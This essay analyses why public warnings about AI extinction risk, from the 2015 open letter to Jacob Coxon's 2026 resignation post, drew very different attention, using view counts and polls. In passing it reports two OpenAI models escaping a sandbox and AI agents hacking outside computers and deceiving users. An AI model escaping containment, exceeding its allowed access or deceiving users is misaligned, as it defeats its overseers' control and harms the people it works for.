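### Hawking, Musk and the letter of 2015

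By 2014 Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking had publicly warned that superhuman AI could end the human race. On 12 January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, which later wrote the pause letter, published an open letter signed by both men, Stuart Russell and dozens of other AI experts. The public then had no AI product comparable to ChatGPT to try.

The letter was much milder than what Hawking and Musk had said themselves. It called for research on keeping AI safe and beneficial, and one signatory, the computer scientist Bart Selman, said its purpose was to inform people without alarming them. The two men's remarks are therefore the better comparison with the extinction statement.

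Those remarks did reach the press, as complaints about the coverage show. Researchers such as Oren Etzioni felt that one-sided media coverage of the risks was giving the field a bad name, and one of the letter's aims was to find common ground with them.

Polls show little effect from the coverage. In YouGov's British series, only 5% picked robots or AI as a likely cause of human extinction in 2016, and the share had hardly risen by early 2022. Nobody seems to have asked the question before 2014, so the 5% could have been a small rise. But Hawking was far better known than Hinton, and his warning evidently did not leave many people thinking of AI as a likely cause of extinction. Monmouth University found in 2015 that Americans were more willing to agree when a pollster raised the idea.

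### Warnings from 2024 to 2026

Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling future superhuman systems, resigned in May 2024. OpenAI had announced a new model, GPT-4o, days before, and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, left the same week. Leike wrote in a post that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports that the post was viewed 6.1 million times.

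On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until scientists broadly agreed that it could be safe and the public supported it. OpenAI had released GPT-5 eleven weeks earlier. Many people were disappointed by how little it improved on earlier models, and many complained about losing GPT-4o.

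Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, days after the company released Claude Opus 4.6. Sharma warned in a resignation letter that "the world is in peril", but attributed the peril to several connected crises as well as AI. According to Lichtenberg, the letter drew about a million views and 5,000 reposts in 48 hours.

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Two OpenAI models had reportedly just escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment for testing software. Lichtenberg gives no figure for the letter's reach.

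On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had helped train models at Anthropic and OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". The Bhutanese's *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, a reprint of an interview with Time, reports that the resignation post had more than 90 million views in under 24 hours. Coxon attributed the resignation to the conclusion that AI was speeding up and was not under control, rather than to any single breakthrough. But the post did follow other alarming news. Common Dreams described reports "piling up" of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) that had hacked outside computers and deceived users.

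Coxon's warning was the most viewed, although Coxon was less eminent than Hawking, who was among the most famous scientists alive, and Leike, who had led a research team. Eminence alone therefore doesn't explain how far a warning spread.

### What a view count leaves out

View counts grow over time, so each figure depends on when it was recorded. On 9 September, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) put Coxon's view count at over 110 million, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) put it at over 115 million. Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that it had passed 150 million by the next afternoon. The fairest comparison is between this later count and Sharma's, because both cover about 48 hours. The ratio is roughly 150 to 1. Lichtenberg does not say how long Leike's post took to reach 6.1 million views, so it may not have spread six times as fast as Sharma's.

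A view on X, where all three posted, means that the post appeared on someone's screen. That person may have scrolled past it, and X may count them again if they see it a second time. Lichtenberg overlooks this when he reports more than 100 million views as "over 100 million accounts".

More importantly, most of the warnings have no view count. X began showing view counts to everyone only in December 2022, and letters on a web page never had them. Hinton's 2023 warning reached people through the New York Times, television and other people's posts. A scale based on views therefore favours warnings that start as a single post.

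A gap of 150 to 1 is still too large to be explained by differences in counting. Coxon's post spread much further on X than Sharma's or Leike's. It is less certain that it drew more attention overall than Hinton's departure or the pause letter. Counting daily searches and news stories about AI and extinction in the same way around each date could settle that, but the accounts of Coxon's success rely on views and on how quickly politicians responded.

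### Polls around the 2026 warnings

At least five polls asked about something like human extinction between October 2025 and September 2026. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites a Yahoo News and YouGov poll from the month of the superintelligence statement. A YouGov poll taken just after Sharma resigned asked about "a technology" rather than AI. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken before the July letter. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that Public First polled 2,064 adults for Politico five to seven days after Coxon's post. Quinnipiac published its results on 30 September.

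| Poll | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo News/YouGov, October 2025 | AI is somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
| YouGov, 18 February–1 March 2026 | Concerned that a technology will end the human race | 41% |
| Jain, 29 May–3 June 2026 | AI is likely to make humanity extinct | 27% |
| Politico/Public First, 13–15 September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
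| Quinnipiac University Poll, published 30 September 2026 | Concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

The poll questions are worded too differently to show whether Coxon increased the fear of extinction. Comparing June's 27% with mid-September's 63% would suggest that fear more than doubled, but the 63% includes 26% who called the risk moderate. Comparing only the 37% who called it significant or almost certain with the 53% of October 2025 would suggest that fear fell.

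Even if the Politico poll had repeated an older question, it could not have isolated the effect of Coxon's post. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published a long essay calling on companies to cooperate on slowing down, and that both Musk and Sam Altman endorsed it.

Quinnipiac asked one question both before the July letter and after Coxon's post. In September, 53% of Americans said AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, which the pollsters describe as little changed from March. The alarm of September therefore did not noticeably turn people against AI in general. They may still have become more afraid of extinction, since that is a separate subject from daily life, as it was in the Rethink Priorities polls of 2023. Even in late September, 52% worried more about people using AI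 to do harm, while 33% worried more about AI agents acting on their own.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked the same core questions about AI in February–March and again in June–July. Both rounds fell between Sharma's resignation and Coxon's, so a third round in the autumn would be an unusually good test of whether answers changed after Coxon's.

Some opinions were formed before Coxon posted. A poll that Common Dreams reported the next day, presumably taken mostly or wholly before the post, found that 63% of Republicans and 72% of Democrats supported a bill on AI. But AI may have been a low priority for voters. In Jain's poll, 27% of voters thought extinction likely, but only 6% of all voters ranked AI among their two most important issues. A viral warning could have changed the 6% figure a great deal without persuading anyone of anything new, and that question would be worth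 asking again.

The warnings also seem to have affected some groups more than others. In YouGov's figures for 2023 and September 2026, concern about AI ending humanity rose among liberals but not among conservatives. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), from a poll of 18–21 September, reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans thought the risks of AI very serious. If people had simply believed the insiders who said they were frightened, concern should have risen among conservatives too. President Trump had dismissed the danger, which may have cancelled the warnings' effect on some of his voters.

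### Explaining the difference

The table sets out what differed between four of the warnings that Lichtenberg compares, all from people who worked at AI companies after 2023.

| Warning | Public opposition to data centers | Incident shortly before | Support from colleagues | Views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leike, May 2024 | Barely existed | Leadership turmoil, but no AI incident | Sutskever left the same week | 6.1 million |
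| Sharma, February 2026 | Turning into a majority | None reported | None reported | About 1 million |
| Employees' letter, July 2026 | Majority | Two OpenAI models reportedly escaped a sandbox | Over 1,100 signatories | No count |
| Coxon, September 2026 | Large majority | Several reports of AI agents out of control | Senior safety researchers at Anthropic | Over 100 million |

Coxon's post is the only one that had every advantage and also has a view count, so the table alone can't show which advantage mattered. Some other comparisons are more useful.

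#### An audience already angry about AI

Lichtenberg's main explanation is that Americans had turned against the industry for reasons unrelated to extinction. Data centers, the large buildings of computers that run AI, had become unpopular because of their effect on electricity bills. He cites several trackers in which opinion moved from an even three-way split to majority opposition in February and March 2026. By September, at least 71% opposed a data center in their own area, and a Republican governor and a Democratic governor who had both welcomed the industry had moved to restrict it.

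Other polls found people growing more negative about AI before September. *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (Fox News, 2026) reports a June poll in which voters named big technology companies as a greater threat to the country than big government, by 52% to 47%. In 2019, voters had named big government as the greater threat, by 58% to 35%. Semafor reports that nearly four in ten adults told Gallup and Bentley University that AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier.

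The explanation does not fit Sharma's case well. Sharma resigned just as opinion was turning against data centers, but drew fewer views than Leike had when hardly anyone objected to them. Sharma may have spoken a few weeks too early, since in January AI still ranked only 29th of 39 issues in importance, although it had risen faster than any other over the year (Blue Rose Research, 2026). Early timing cannot explain the response to the July letter, because the public was already hostile by then. Its signatories were also more senior than Coxon, yet Lichtenberg found that it brought no political response like the one in September.

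Anger about data centers cannot have been necessary either, because the pause letter and Hinton's departure made headlines around the world before data centers were a political issue. That anger explains the politicians' behaviour in 2026 better than the first day's views. Within about 48 hours, Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, had called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders was already working on legislation to pause AI development. Politicians whose voters were complaining about AI companies risked little by taking a warning about those companies seriously.

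#### Incidents and quiet releases

A new model shortly before a warning is not enough to make the warning spread. Leike and Sharma both spoke within days of a major model release but reached far fewer people than Coxon, who did not point to any release. GPT-5 was one of the most anticipated products in the industry's history, but people mostly complained about it.

An incident may draw more attention to AI risk than a release, because it shows a system doing something its makers did not want, while a release mostly shows it doing what they advertise. Engagious (2026), a consultancy that tested messages about AI on voters in August, found that people considered arguments about catastrophe plausible only after it added a real case involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. But it also changed the script to admit that AI risk sounds like science fiction (respondents brought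 up *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*), so that admission may partly explain the change.

The July letter also suggests that an incident can explain only part of the attention a warning receives. The letter came much closer in time to the reported escape of the OpenAI models than Coxon's post did, yet it seems to have had less effect. Perhaps several incidents are harder to dismiss than one. The warnings were also very different. The letter asked for policy tools, while Coxon gave up a job and said that AI could kill people.

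#### Colleagues who agreed

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed Coxon's claim, which made it harder to dismiss as one young researcher's opinion. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10% and said that Anthropic had no plan for controlling superintelligence. According to Axios, this made the warning "vastly more explosive". Two other Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also supported Coxon.

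The July letter had more than 1,100 such supporters, so the number of colleagues can't explain the difference. What they said may matter more. Hubinger, who still worked for the company in question, gave a figure that anyone can understand. Coxon had left two months before receiving any company shares, and pointed out that there was nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". That answered the suspicion that such warnings are marketing. In the Politico poll, 26% of Americans held that suspicion, while about half thought AI leaders were sincere.

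But Hubinger's endorsement can't have caused views that came before it. An hourly record of views would show whether the post was already spreading at full speed when the endorsement appeared. If it was, the post's success led to the endorsement at least as much as the endorsement led to the success. That would fit a threshold model, in which one person's act makes the next person willing to act.

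#### Luck

Lichtenberg's "less comfortable explanation" is that Coxon's post started a cascade for more or less arbitrary reasons, such as which accounts shared it first. Simple arithmetic shows how small the initial advantage could have been. Suppose that S people see a post at the start and each viewer leads on average r others to see it, where r is below one. The total audience is then

S ÷ (1 − r)

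If the post reaches 100,000 people at the start and r is 0.9, it reaches a million in total, about as many as Sharma's did. If r is 0.999, it reaches 100 million. Raising the rate of sharing by 11% therefore multiplies the audience by 100. Angrier readers, a recent incident or a colleague's endorsement could each have caused an increase that large.

In this model, though, luck among ordinary readers almost cancels out. If 100,000 people start the process and everyone decides independently whether to share, repeated runs with r at 0.9 would typically differ by only about 1%. Luck could produce a hundredfold difference only if a few decisions had very large effects, such as those made by accounts with millions of followers or by the software that chooses what X shows people. That is quite possible, and X's own records could show whether it happened.

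Choosing to study Coxon's post because it drew the most attention probably also means choosing the warning that luck helped most. A fairer test would look at the next similar warnings, however much attention they drew. Three days after Coxon's post, International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026) reported that Benton and a Google DeepMind researcher, Josh Engels, were leaving for independent safety work after raising concerns of their own. The public was still angry, and the incidents that preceded Coxon's post were still recent. If those conditions explain the attention his post drew, these announcements should have drawn nearly as much, unless people had tired of such warnings by then.
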